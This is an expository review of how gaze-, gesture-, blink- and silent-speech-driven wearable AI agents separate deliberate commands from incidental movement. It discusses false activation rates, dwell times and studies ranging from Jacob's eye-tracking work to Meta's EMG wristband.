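# Telling deliberate commands from involuntary signals in AI agents that read the body

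## What makes a movement a command?

Some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) take instructions from body movements. Sensors in headsets, glasses and wristbands track where the wearer looks, how the fingers move or which words the lips form, and software turns some of these movements into instructions. But people also move their eyes, hands and faces for other reasons, so the software has to work out which movements the wearer meant as commands. When it gets this wrong, it either acts without being asked or ignores a command.

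In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a case that shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate movement from an involuntary one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz retells it in *Thick Description*. Two boys each quickly close the right eyelid. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend to let him in on a plot. A camera trained on their eyelids would record the same movement for both boys, but only the second has communicated anything.

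According to Geertz, a winker, unlike someone whose eye twitches, acts on purpose, addresses one person in particular, has a definite message, uses a code that both people know, and hides the message from everyone else. All of this except the secrecy also applies to a person instructing a machine. The code is then the set of gestures the manufacturer chose. Manufacturers tend to choose easy movements, such as a look, a nod or a pinch, but people also make these constantly for other reasons.

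### Three classes of movement

A *command* is a movement a person makes to instruct the agent. Every other movement is *incidental behaviour*. Some incidental behaviour is involuntary, and much of it is voluntary but has nothing to do with the agent.

| | Eye | Hand | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | a reflex blink at a speck of dust; a glance that jumps to a sudden flash | tremor; the jerk of a startled hand | an eyelid twitch; a yawn |
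| Voluntary, not addressed to the agent | reading a price tag; watching a friend talk | taking a pinch of salt; waving to a neighbour | winking at a colleague; mouthing the words of a song |
| Command | holding the gaze on a virtual button to press it | touching thumb to finger to select an item | mouthing a request to the agent |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. Eye movements fit the table worst. Someone reading a page has chosen to read, but hasn't chosen each small jump their eyes make along the line. Gaze control therefore has the Midas touch problem, the risk of selecting whatever the eyes happen to land on.

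Even a headset that detected voluntary movement perfectly would mistake some actions for commands. It would discard tremors and reflex blinks, but it would still accept the movement of a cook taking a pinch of salt, because the cook pinches on purpose. The cook means to season the soup, not to instruct the headset, and no measurement of how deliberate the pinch was can tell those two intentions apart.

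Ryle's example also includes a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends. In another version, he first practises the parody alone in front of a mirror. He contracts his eyelid on purpose and imitates a recognised signal, but he isn't winking at anybody. Similarly, someone showing a friend how a device's pinch gesture works makes the gesture without meaning it as a command. As Geertz tells it, the parodist exaggerates the wink, so a detector that looks for large, clear, well-formed gestures could score the parody higher than a real wink.

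Ryle stipulated that the movements match. Real twitches and winks may differ in speed or shape, as may a pinch of salt and a pinch meant for a headset, so his example doesn't rule out software learning to tell them apart. It shows only that knowing a movement was voluntary isn't enough to know whom it was for. Evidence of that often lies outside the muscle, such as whether a friend is standing opposite or whether there is anything on the display to select.

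Speech researchers use the term *addressability* for whether an utterance is meant for the device. The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main constraints on spoken input and cites WearVox, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a wearable assistant ignores side-talk. For gaze, the survey lists unwanted activation and cites EyeGesener, a system that looks for intentional eye gestures and filters out everyday eye movements. For touch and hand gestures, it lists neither problem, only power, learnability and fatigue, and it describes these channels as more deliberate. That description is fair for a finger on the frame of the glasses, but less obviously so for a hand moving in the air, since the wearer may be waving to a neighbour.

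### Two kinds of error

A *false activation* happens when the system acts without a command from the person, and a *missed command* happens when the person gives a command but the system does not act.

Many detectors turn a short stretch of sensor data into a score for how much it resembles a command, and act if the score exceeds a threshold. Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold. The two error rates are then

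$$P(\text{false activation}) = P(s > t \mid \text{incidental behaviour})$$

$$P(\text{missed command}) = P(s \le t \mid \text{command})$$

Raising the threshold *t* can only lower the share of involuntary signals accepted and raise the share of commands missed. In an invented example, a detector for deliberate blinks gives ordinary blinks scores that form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and command blinks scores that form the same curve around 3. With the threshold halfway, at 1.5, the detector accepts 6.7% of ordinary blinks and misses 6.7% of commands. At 2, it accepts 2.3% of ordinary blinks and misses 16% of commands. At 3, it accepts about one ordinary blink in 740 and misses half of all commands.

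No setting of this detector improves both figures at once. That takes a detector whose scores for the two kinds of blink overlap less. If better sensors moved the average score for command blinks to 4, a threshold of 2 would make each error rate 2.3%. The trade-off is also a little less rigid in practice, because a wearer whose blinks keep going unnoticed will probably start to exaggerate them, which shifts the curve.

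Studies report false activations in several units, and the choice of unit greatly affects how good a detector looks. For example, with the threshold still at 2, a wearer might blink involuntarily 900 times an hour (fifteen times a minute, an ordinary rate) and give ten commands in that hour.

- Per opportunity, the false activation rate is 2.3%.
- Per hour, there are about 20 false activations.
- Per selection, 71% of everything the system does is a mistake, because those 20 stand beside only 8 or so commands that it recognised.

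All three figures describe the same detector in the same hour. If the wearer instead selected targets one after another in a laboratory, at 300 an hour, the share of mistaken selections would fall from 71% to under 8%. The detector and the ordinary blinks would be the same, but there would be many more real commands. The error rate per selection in such a study is therefore a poor guide to a device that somebody wears all day and commands only occasionally.

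Rates in the other units can also be misleading. An hour of reading at a desk contains far fewer hand movements than an hour of cooking, so a rate per hour means little unless the activity is reported. A rate per opportunity depends on how the researchers divide time into opportunities. A detector that makes ten judgements a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even if 99.9% of its judgements on idle movement are right, it makes 36 errors in an hour of idle movement. Neighbouring judgements draw on much the same data, so one awkward scratch may account for several of those errors. Converting one unit into another requires the number of opportunities per hour and the number of commands per hour. Without them, published rates in different units can't be compared directly.

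### What reads the body in late 2026

Headsets with eye tracking are the most complete example. Apple's Vision Pro follows the eyes with cameras inside the headset and the hands with cameras facing outwards. The wearer looks at an item and taps thumb and finger together to select it.

According to market figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. The paper also notes that glasses can pick up sight, sound, eye movement, head motion and physiological signals. The latest arrivals are Google and Samsung's camera glasses, which run Google's Gemini assistant. Pero (2026) tried them for *Samsung and Google's Smart Glasses Are Meta's First Real Competition* before their 10 December release in stores, where prices start at $395. Google's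 announcement, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026), advertises hands-free help and a 12-megapixel camera.

Hands-free control of smart glasses still mostly means talking. All twelve products that Yuan and colleagues compare have microphones and touch controls, so the usual way to instruct the glasses is to speak or tap. Motion sensors in the frame can also pick up head gestures, so some of the hardware for other kinds of command is already there. Some models, including Xiaomi's, pair an always-on, low-power chip that monitors for wake words and motion with a main processor that sleeps until it is needed. This saves battery, but it also means that a false activation can happen at any time while the glasses are on.

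Meta's Neural Band wristband reads muscle activity through electrodes on the skin, a technique called surface electromyography (EMG). In August 2026 Meta opened a handwriting feature to early-access users of its Ray-Ban Display glasses. According to Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026), the wearer draws letters with an index finger on a firm surface, and the band turns the muscle signals into questions for the AI, requests for directions or messages to other people. The feature works only if the user has switched it on in the settings and the display is active, which reduces the risk of accidental input. Software on the device also corrects spelling as the wearer writes, so a correctly spelled message doesn't prove that the finger movements were accurate.

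Few people yet wear silent-speech devices, which recognise words that the wearer mouths without making a sound. *Tiny tooth clip lets you talk to AI without saying a word* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes InvisiSpeech, an ETH Zurich device that clips onto a molar and picks up the vibrations of mouthed words. *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without speaking a word* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the startup Subvocal is taking pre-orders for glasses that track the muscles of the mouth by radar and are due to ship in early 2027. In *Chasing silent speech* (Wilson, 2026), TACIT's co-founder says the company spent four years on electrode patches for the face before it switched to radio sensing and built headphones. Schenck suggests that people who already mouth words while proofreading may be ideal customers. They may also be the hardest to serve, because they mouth complete sentences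 that they don't mean for anyone.

### From a menu to an agent

For most of their history, these interfaces controlled menus. A false activation opened the wrong panel, and the wearer saw it and closed it with a second selection.

An agent can do more with the same signal. Google's glasses can already change the lights or switch on the air conditioning at home while the wearer is out, as Pero notes, and VisionClaw, a research system for glasses, can shop and operate devices. Meta is bringing its Muse agent to its glasses, and *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight while jogging. A jogger wipes away sweat, looks at whatever goes past and nods to other runners. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Muse will accept a nod as an answer, but an agent that did could read out a fare and then mistake a nod to another runner for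 approval to book it.

An agent turns one signal into a chain of steps, and it may finish the first few before the wearer notices. Some steps can't be undone. The wearer may get a refund for a cancelled booking, but can't take back a message that a friend has already read.

Agents also fill in what a short signal leaves out. Yuan and colleagues describe GazePointAR, which combines gaze, pointing and the conversation so far to work out what a wearer means by "this", and SpeechLess, which remembers places and objects so that a few words are enough. This is a large part of what makes such systems pleasant to use, but the agent has to guess more when the wearer supplies less. A stray click on a menu is usually easy to recognize as a mistake, whereas an agent can use context to turn a stray glance into a sensible errand that the wearer might have wanted on another day. A sensible result is therefore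 weak evidence that the wearer asked for it.

It also gets harder to notice the mistake in time. Six of the twelve products in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues have no display, so they can't highlight a target before acting on it. The survey proposes that such glasses name the object aloud and let the wearer confirm or correct it.

An agent still shouldn't require more evidence before every action, because missing some commands has serious consequences. If a menu misses a pinch, the wearer can just pinch again, but an agent that misses a hand raised to mean "stop" will continue with a purchase or keep moving a machine.

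## How often do gaze interfaces act when the user is only looking?

No reliable figure seems to exist for how many times an hour a gaze interface acts on a look that wasn't a command. Published error rates range from under 1% to 41%, but they come from very different tasks, and most count something other than these unintended actions. How often such actions happen depends a lot on how long the eyes have to rest on something before the software selects it, and on how many selectable things are in view.

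### How software finds a fixation

People see sharply only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina that covers about one degree of the scene. To see anything else clearly, they have to move their eyes, which they do in sudden jumps called saccades. Between saccades, the eye rests on one spot for roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, which is called a fixation. Even during a fixation, the eye makes small jittery movements, usually of less than a degree, that the person doesn't notice.

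Robert Jacob, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked out how to turn this into computer input and described the work in *What You Look At Is What You Get* (Jacob, 1990) and at greater length in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991). His eye tracker reported a gaze position 60 times a second. When someone looked at a few points on a screen for three seconds, the tracker produced a jagged line with gaps where it had lost the eye. Jacob first tried smoothing the line with a moving average. That steadied the fixations but also turned the jumps into slow glides that the eye had never made.

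He then wrote rules that look for fixations directly:

1. Wait for 100 milliseconds of data (six readings) in which the gaze stays within about 0.5 degrees.
2. Report that a fixation has started, and take the average of those readings as its location.
3. Count later readings within about one degree as part of the same fixation.
4. End the fixation after 50 milliseconds of readings outside that range.
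5. Ignore gaps of up to 200 milliseconds, such as blinks.

These rules reduced the three seconds of jagged gaze data to about six fixations, much closer to what the person thought he had been doing. Averaging over more readings would have located each fixation better but delayed the screen's response. Users hardly noticed a delay of 100 milliseconds.

Phone apps now use looser rules because a hand-held camera gives noisier data. The app in *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (2025) selects a target after 500 milliseconds if at least 70% of the gaze points fall inside it and their average position does too.

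This kind of filtering reduces noise and gives a good estimate of where the eyes rested, but it provides no information about why they rested there.

### Jacob's answer to the Midas touch problem

Jacob compared the problem of unintended gaze commands to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. He found it empowering at first when the computer responded to a look, but soon every glance set off another command. He thought it impossible in general to tell whether a look was meant as a command, so he tried to find designs that avoided the problem in particular tasks.

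One of Jacob's test screens showed ships on a map, next to a window with details of the selected ship. Users could select a ship by looking at it and pressing a button, or just by looking at it for long enough. The second method was much more convenient, and a dwell time of 150 to 250 milliseconds gave excellent results. Users felt almost as if the system was carrying out their intentions before they expressed them.

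Most fixations last at least 200 milliseconds, so with this short dwell time the computer selected nearly every ship the user looked at. The setting still worked because unwanted selections were harmless. The wrong ship's details appeared in a window the user wasn't looking at, and the next glance at a ship replaced them. When the user did turn to that window, it showed the last ship they had looked at, presumably the one they were interested in.

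Jacob therefore used a short dwell time only where the user could easily undo a wrong selection by looking at the right object. He required a button press where undoing was harder. He decided against using a blink because people would have to think about when they blinked.

In Jacob's menus, looking at a title for 400 milliseconds opened the menu, and looking at an item for 100 milliseconds highlighted it. Neither step carried out a command, and looking away for 600 milliseconds closed the menu. To carry out the highlighted command, the user could press a button or keep looking for one second. Jacob found the button more convenient. The dwell time had to be longer than it takes to read an unfamiliar item, so users had to stare unnaturally to choose by gaze.

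He reported no case where a dwell time over three quarters of a second was useful on its own. People don't normally fixate on one spot for that long, and while they wait, they begin to suspect that the system has crashed.

Jacob called all these "observations" rather than findings, and gave no counts of wrong selections. His rule about undoing is a designer's judgement, though a sensible one. Much of what an agent does, such as sending messages, would fail that rule.

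### What a longer dwell time costs

A dwell time separates commands from other looks only to the extent that people look longer when they mean to give a command. A longer dwell time prevents some mistakes but slows every command.

Majaranta, MacKenzie and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Feedback and Dwell Time on Eye Typing Speed and Accuracy*, measured both effects with a real eye tracker. Students typed short Finnish phrases by looking at the keys of an on-screen keyboard. The dwell time alone sets a ceiling on typing speed. If a word is five characters and the dwell time is $t$ seconds, then

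$$\text{maximum words per minute} = \frac{60}{5t}$$

The students stayed well below the ceiling, because they also had to find each key.

| | 900 ms dwell | 450 ms dwell |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed (words per minute) | 13 | 27 |
| Average speed reached (words per minute) | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Extra keystrokes due to corrected mistakes | about 9% | 17–28%, depending on feedback |
| Errors left in the finished text | 0.5% | 1.2% |
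| Students' opinion of the dwell time | too long by the end, and tiring | "just right" for 80% |

Each corrected mistake adds two keystrokes, one for the wrong letter and one for the delete key. The students therefore typed about 4.5% of letters wrongly at the long dwell time and between 8.5% and 14% at the short one. Few of these mistakes remain in the finished text, because the students deleted nearly all the wrong letters. Everyone who used the short dwell time had already practised with the long one, so some of the gain in speed must come from practice, and beginners might have made even more mistakes at the short dwell time.

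The worst result came when the computer spoke each letter aloud as its only feedback. Students kept their eyes on the key while they listened, as people often do when attending to something else, and the computer typed the letter again. Majaranta and colleagues had expected this and raised the dwell time for a repeated letter to 570 milliseconds, but for many people that wasn't enough.

With practice, people can manage shorter dwell times. *A Fitts' Law Study of Click and Dwell Interaction* (Hansen, Rajanna and colleagues, 2018) cites expert typists who used a dwell time of 282 milliseconds with an error rate of 0.36%. But typists know where the keys are and don't need to study them. *Eye Movements and Human-Computer Interaction* (Majaranta, Räihä and colleagues) says that tasks that take some thought and have a higher penalty for mistakes typically need a second or more. The media player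 in *Mind the Gaze* (2025) uses one second for lists so that people can read the titles before they select one.

Jacob's objections to long dwell times have only partly held up. One was that users suspect the system has crashed, which designers can address by showing progress. In one of the typing experiments, the letter on the key shrank while the dwell time ran. Students looked away too early and had to look back about 0.30 times per character without the shrinking, compared with 0.19 times with it.

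Some people also choose long dwell times when they can set their own. In *Beyond Activation* (Ma, Zhang and Ishiguro, 2026), 25 people set the dwell time for activating an assistant in an augmented-reality headset, which displayed the progress of each activation. They chose times from 100 milliseconds to 1.8 seconds, with a median of 800 milliseconds, slightly above the limit Jacob suggested. Others prefer not to rely on dwell time at all. In the virtual-reality game described in *The interplay of user preference and precision in different gaze-based interaction methods* (Severitt, Agarwala and colleagues, 2025), players' favourite way to confirm a selection was to nod.

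### Small error rates and thousands of fixations

The eyes give a detector far more chances to go wrong than the hands do. The following numbers are only an illustration. Someone who makes three fixations a second makes 10,800 an hour. If each has a 1% chance of triggering something, then

$$10{,}800 \times 0.01 = 108 \text{ false activations an hour}$$

To bring false activations down to one an hour, the chance per fixation would have to fall to about 0.01%.

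The number for a real device will be lower if most fixations land on things that can't be selected. So besides lengthening the dwell time, designers can reduce false activations by making fewer things selectable or by putting those things where people seldom look.

### A large study without an eye tracker

In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) analysed data from 69 people who selected highlighted targets from a ring of eight. The error rate was 19.1% for gaze and 1.8% for the hand. Of the gaze errors, 99.2% were slips, which they define as selections of a target the person hadn't intended to select. The rest were timeouts. Participants also rated gaze as more work, giving it 46 points out of 100 and the hand 39.

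The experiment didn't track anyone's eyes, so it can't show that gaze interfaces act on stray looks about a fifth of the time. Participants used a mouse or trackpad at their own computers in both conditions. In the hand condition, they clicked on the target as usual. In the gaze condition, software made the cursor behave like the output of an eye tracker, so it froze during fast movements, jittered during slow ones and lagged slightly. Participants selected a target by keeping the cursor on it for 500 milliseconds.

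Participants could look anywhere without moving the cursor, so seeing did not conflict with selecting. The slips happened while they were steering an awkward cursor by hand.

The split between types of error is also weaker evidence of the Midas touch than the paper takes it to be. Gaze produced slips and the hand produced almost only misses, but the selection rules would probably have produced much the same split whatever had caused the errors. A dwell selection can happen only when the cursor is resting on a target, so someone using gaze can select the wrong thing or run out of time but can hardly miss. Someone using a mouse can click beside the target, which the paper counts as a miss.

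The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of jitter, lag and dwell time, because the simulated "gaze" had all three while the "hand" was a precise mouse with a button. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian reasonably see the simulation as a strength, because they could set every source of noise exactly and others can repeat the experiment, but they also say that somebody still has to check the pattern with real eye trackers. Until then, the study is decent evidence that people make many wrong selections with a jittery cursor and a half-second dwell, even when they are trying to hit one highlighted target. It provides little evidence about what happens when they aren't trying to select anything.

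In half of the blocks, the software hid unimportant parts of the display when a participant started to do badly with simulated gaze. The error rate was 18.2% with this help and 19.1% without it, so display clutter can't have been the main cause of the errors.

### What real eye trackers show

*GazeBlend* (Namnakani, Abdrabou and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eyes with the front camera of an iPhone. The 24 participants, sometimes seated and sometimes walking along a corridor, had to turn to the second page of a home screen, open a music player, skip to a given track and play it. When they made every selection by dwell, which meant looking at a target for 800 milliseconds, 41% of their selections on the home screen were wrong, compared with 5% in the music player.

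Much of the difference seems to come from the layout. The home screen had eight targets and the player had three. On the home screen, participants first stared at an arrow to turn the page. When the new page appeared, their eyes were still on the same spot, and they often activated something by accident on the way to the music player. When they turned pages with a sideways sweep of the eyes instead, the share of wrong selections fell to 21%.

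The Midas touch accounts for only some of these errors. The tracking software has a stated accuracy of 1.6 degrees and each target was about 2.1 degrees across, so someone looking at the middle of an icon could easily register as looking just outside it. A wrong selection might mean that the person was only looking, or that they chose one icon and the phone picked its neighbour, and the published rate combines the two.

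In a study by Ma and colleagues, each participant planned a trip with a companion and woke an augmented-reality assistant by looking at it for a length of time they had chosen. One of the 500 recorded events was an accidental activation.

Ma and colleagues warn that this isn't a false activation rate. Staff recorded 20 events per person, nearly all of them attempts to talk to the assistant, and nobody counted how often people looked at it without meaning to wake it. The conditions were also favourable. The only thing to activate was a figure about 20 centimetres tall, which participants had placed out of their way. A small red heart showed them the headset's estimate of where they were looking. Ordinary users wouldn't have this marker, and it may have made participants more careful.

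Missed commands were far more common in that study. In 29 of the 496 attempts to talk to the assistant, it wasn't listening when the person began to speak. In six of these, the person spoke before the dwell time was up. In the other 23, the assistant had woken but stopped listening after the person looked away. Keeping it awake for longer would have helped in those 23 cases, but it also increases the risk that the assistant will listen to speech meant for someone else. Three times, it was still listening when the wearer turned to speak to the companion.

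Many laboratory tests can't detect false activations. Hansen and colleagues had 22 people select targets in a headset with a 300-millisecond dwell, using gaze, head movements and a mouse in turn. Selections took about 800 milliseconds on average. Hansen and colleagues note that errors weren't possible with dwell selection, so they report no error rate for it. A test like this is a reasonable way to measure speed, but it doesn't show how often the same headset would select something by accident while its wearer looks around a room.

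### Outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the targets, their size and their spacing, and the participant nearly always wants to select something and usually knows what. These conditions don't hold in a kitchen or on a street, where people watch a pan or a friend's face for many seconds without wanting anything from a computer. Even an interface that requires a long dwell time would often treat these looks as commands.

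Real objects also make the dwell time harder to set. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people chose objects for a robot arm by looking at them, while a human operator stood in for the control software (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up). The longest gaze at an object before the robot moved lasted 5.6 seconds. The measured dwell times varied with the size of the object and the direction of the gaze, and were short for a food item close to the user because the tracker was less accurate towards the edge of its range. The same threshold is therefore stricter for some objects than for others, regardless of what the person wants. Majaranta, Räihä and colleagues add that tracking gets much worse outdoors and on the move, where the light keeps changing.

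The closest thing to a measurement in daily life comes from *VergeIO* (2025), a pair of glasses that responds to deliberate changes in vergence (the inward or outward turn of the eyes as they focus nearer or farther away) rather than to dwell time. Six people wore the glasses for about ten minutes in each of three activities, without giving any commands. The software judged the signal in short windows and wrongly accepted as commands 0.50% of them while people read on a computer screen, 1.45% while they walked outdoors and talked, and 2.43% while they ate and used a phone or watched a film.

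Eating therefore produced about five times as many errors as reading, with the same glasses and the same people. If the software made one judgement a second (an invented figure, for scale), these rates would mean about 18 false activations in an hour of reading and 87 in an hour of eating. Requiring wearers to raise an eyebrow to switch the detector on brought all three rates close to zero, but added a movement before a command.

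## How often do ordinary hand and face movements set off a detector?

Published counts of false activations by hand and face detectors range from about four an hour, for glasses that cyclists tried in 2026, to about 700 an hour, for cameras pointed at people on a sofa in 2015. Nobody seems to have counted false activations over a whole day of wear. Most published accuracy figures come from tests in which people did little except give commands.

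### How a detector reads a continuous stream

Sensor data doesn't mark where a gesture begins or ends, so the software cuts the data into short overlapping stretches, called windows, and classifies each one. In *SonarWatch*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype smartwatch that plays a sound too high for most people to hear and uses microphones to pick up how a nearby hand changes it. Almost every tap on the watch in their recordings took less than 300 milliseconds, so they made each window 300 milliseconds long and started a new one every 150 milliseconds. If the windows started more than 300 milliseconds apart, some taps would fall between them, while starting windows very close together would use more computing power.

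At this pace the watch classifies 24,000 windows an hour, labeling each as one of eleven gestures or "no gesture". If the wearer gives ten commands in that hour, the correct label is "no gesture" for nearly every window.

Accuracy tests usually contain a very different mix of movements from everyday life. *EITWatch* (2026) describes a watch that senses hand gestures from the electrical properties of the wrist. In one test, twelve people made six small gestures on request, and the software identified 91.5% of them correctly. The researchers had already marked the stretch of data containing each gesture, and the software chose a gesture by a vote among the time windows inside that stretch, so it never had to detect whether a gesture had occurred. It recognised one of the six, "relax", 99% of the time, but a hand relaxing on request is much easier to classify than a hand doing an everyday task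 such as chopping an onion.

SonarWatch's headline accuracy is similar, at 93.7%. Shi and colleagues shuffled everyone's data together, trained the software on nine tenths and tested it on the rest, so the training data included the same people making the same gestures. In a live test with eight new people, accuracy was 90.5%, but that figure also covers only gestures the experimenter had asked for.

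### An hour in front of the television

The Nest Protect smoke alarm let people silence it with a wave, but ordinary arm movements could silence it too. Freeman, Jota and colleagues (2015) use this example in *A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts* to show why designers should study what people do when they aren't giving commands.

People tend not to behave naturally when told to, so Freeman and colleagues built a living room in their laboratory, with a sofa, two armchairs, a television and a games console. Thirteen groups of four people, nearly all of whom already knew each other, spent an hour there watching films, playing games or talking. The researchers put the snacks within reach of only two seats and supplied a single game controller, so people had to keep passing things around. Two Microsoft Kinect depth cameras tracked their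 bodies, producing 52 person-hours of recordings.

In seven of the groups, a small screen prompted someone to make a gesture about every three minutes. The four gestures were a sideways swipe, a wave, a point at the television and an "AirTap", in which the whole hand pushes forward and comes back. A researcher watching from nearby decided when the person had made the gesture.

Freeman and colleagues then ran a gesture recogniser over the recordings. It used hidden Markov models, which treat a gesture as a series of stages, each with its own likely hand positions and speeds. Each version of a gesture had its own model. A separate threshold model represented all other movement, but the researchers built it from the gesture models rather than from examples of people eating or scratching. The software reported a gesture when the final stage of a gesture model fitted the data better than every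 stage of the threshold model.

The gesture models classified test examples from six volunteers with 99% accuracy. Adding the threshold model reduced accuracy to 83%. In the living room, the recogniser produced 73,729 false activations.

| Original gesture | False activations | Replacement gesture | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swipe | 38,005 | Pause briefly, then swipe | 2,494 |
| Point | 19,120 | Draw a large circle with the arm extended | 5,409 |
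| Wave | 15,716 | Raise the forearm and circle the hand | 5,172 |
| AirTap | 888 | Push forward, then flick upwards | 268 |
| Total | 73,729 | | 13,343 |

Freeman and colleagues report that the original total of 73,729 false activations works out to one every 5.1 seconds per participant, or about 700 an hour. But that total over 52 hours is one every 2.5 seconds, and they don't explain the difference. Either rate would make the system unusable.

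The recogniser also missed most real commands. Of the 140 prompted gestures, the cameras tracked only 62 properly, and the software detected 48% of those, or about 30. If the untracked gestures count as missed, it caught roughly one command in five. Because the system did so badly on both kinds of error, changing the threshold couldn't have fixed it.

### Tracking faults and look-alike movements

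Some of these errors came from the cameras. For 41 of the 140 prompted gestures, there was no body-tracking data. In 15 cases the tracker mistook something else for the hand, often the person's torso, a leg or part of the furniture. In 11 it found a body in the wrong place, for example among the objects in front of the participants, and in six it merged two people who were sitting close together. Freeman and colleagues also looked at 20 false activations of each gesture and traced many to poor tracking. They don't say how many, so we can't tell how much a better camera alone would have helped.

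Other false activations happened while the tracking was good. Scratching often registered as a wave, and leaning back with the arms along the armrests looked like pointing. Stretching set off the AirTap or the point, and reaching for something could look like a point or a swipe. A better camera would record these movements more accurately, but a recogniser that judged only the path of the hand could still accept them as commands.

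Participants also imitated the gestures on purpose. When someone missed a prompt, a friend would often remind them by making a movement much like the one on the screen, until the researchers asked people to stop. People with a gesture-controlled television would presumably also imitate its gestures when explaining it to a guest.

The replacement gestures in the table reduced false activations by a factor of 5.5 without changing the recogniser's design. Adding a short pause before the swipe helped most, probably because people rarely hold still before they reach for something. But the researchers designed these gestures using the same recordings they tested them on, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Nobody in the living room performed the new gestures, so the test couldn't show how many the software would miss. Even with the replacement gestures, there were 13,343 false activations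 in 52 person-hours, or about 257 per person per hour.

The deliberate gestures also became subtler and more individual over the hour, and people often repeated one several times in quick succession. A detector set up with someone's first careful attempts may therefore miss more of their later ones. Participants put less effort into the gestures here, where a lenient human was accepting them, but people may exaggerate for a machine that ignores them.

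The tracking software was an early version, and the recogniser was trained on data from six volunteers, far fewer than newer ones use. The rate of 700 an hour therefore can't be used as an estimate for a device sold in 2026. The list of look-alike movements is much less dated, because people still scratch, stretch and pass each other food.

### Waiting for three windows to agree

A simple way to reduce false activations is to wait for more evidence. In the live test of SonarWatch, the eight participants made each gesture ten times sitting and ten times standing. The watch also registered 103 "false touches", meaning responses to gestures that nobody had made. Of these, 81 were gestures performed near the watch without touching it. Shi and colleagues changed the rule so that the watch responded only when three windows in a row showed the same gesture. This reduced the false touches from 103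 to 61.

That is a modest gain compared with what simple arithmetic would suggest. If each window had an independent chance $p$ of showing a particular gesture by mistake, then

$$P(\text{three in a row}) = p^3$$

With $p$ at 1%, that is one in a million, which would have removed almost every false touch if neighbouring windows were independent. But each window shares half its data with the next, and a hand that happens to rest in the wrong position for a second will look wrong in every window of that second. Requiring agreement therefore removes brief flickers but is much less effective against a sustained movement that resembles a gesture.

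The rule also delays every response by 300 milliseconds, the time between the first window and the third. Any single moment falls inside only two windows, so a very quick tap may never produce three matching windows. Shi and colleagues don't report how many real gestures the stricter rule rejected, so it's hard to judge whether the rule was worth using.

They found two causes for the remaining errors, much like those in the living room. First, a squeezed wire in the prototype could disturb the sound signal, though this was rare. Second, when some people raised a wrist, the back of the hand touched the microphone, which resembles a deliberate tap.

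The count of 103 can't be turned into an hourly rate because Shi and colleagues don't say how long the sessions lasted. They also counted false touches only while the hand was raised, reasoning that people don't use a watch with the arm down. That is fair for a watch that ignores touches while the arm is down, but for one that keeps detecting them, the count leaves out all the time the hand spends in pockets, on tables and inside shopping bags.

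### Meta's wristband

A wristband that reads muscle activity avoids many of the cameras' faults, since it works in the dark and with the hand out of sight. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes the research version of Meta's band, which has 48 electrode pins and uses a neural network to identify gestures from their signals.

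Earlier systems of this kind usually needed calibration for each wearer. Meta's researchers wanted software that would work for new wearers without it, so they collected gesture data from 4,900 people. Participants pinched with the index or middle finger, tapped the thumb or swiped it in one of four directions, mostly at moments set by a computer. They did this in several positions, including with the arm hanging down or the hand in the lap.

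About a third of the training data showed movements that weren't commands. Participants snapped or flicked their fingers on request, or did longer activities such as typing on a keyboard. Training the network on these movements is an advance over the threshold model in the living-room study. But all the recording took place in controlled settings, and someone had to think of each distracting activity and ask for it, so the data misses many that occur during a day at home.

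The network estimates the probability of each gesture 200 times a second. In the live test, the software reported a gesture when its probability rose above 0.5. Twenty-four people who were new to the task used the band to steer a cartoon character around a grid, with eight thumb swipes and five other gestures in each round. After practice they completed a median of 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a separate group using a Nintendo game controller. Depending on which gesture the game called for, 89% to 95% of the detected actions were correct. Some of the errors were the players' own, since people using the controller also made wrong moves.

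Kaifosh and Reardon report no false activation rate for daily life. Their main accuracy measure for the gesture software on recorded data takes the prompted gestures for which the software detected something and counts how many it confused with another gesture. They left out undetected gestures partly because participants sometimes didn't follow the prompt, which is a sensible reason. But the measure also ignores detections with no prompt nearby, so it doesn't count false activations.

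In the live game, an unwanted detection could count as a mistake because it might move the character the wrong way. But the players were there to give commands, so the test provides almost no information about how often the band would act when they didn't want it to. Its purpose was to show that strangers can control a computer with the band at a useful speed, which it did.

Kaifosh and Reardon also write that the band allows "direct intentional motor signal detection from the muscle". The signals do show that the nervous system has activated certain muscles, but a cook pinching salt produces them too.

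### Blinks

A single blink would make a poor command even with a perfect sensor, because people blink often without meaning to. *A Hands-free Spatial Selection and Interaction Technique using Gaze and Blink Input* (2025) reports that people in virtual environments blink spontaneously 6 to 30 times a minute, with an average of 17. At that average, a detector that registered every blink would produce about 1,000 false activations an hour. *Exploration of Hands-free Text Entry Techniques For Virtual Reality* (2020) gives a typical range of 10 to 20 blinks a minute and cites evidence that people blink more in a headset than at an ordinary monitor.

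Detecting blinks accurately is not enough to tell which ones are commands. *Non-contact, real-time eye blink detection with capacitive sensing* (2022) describes glasses that detected blinks while volunteers talked, read and drove. In one everyday test, 91% of the detections were real blinks, and the glasses caught 99% of all blinks. That accuracy suits a device that monitors drivers for fatigue, but if a device took blinks as commands, nearly all of those correct detections would be false activations.

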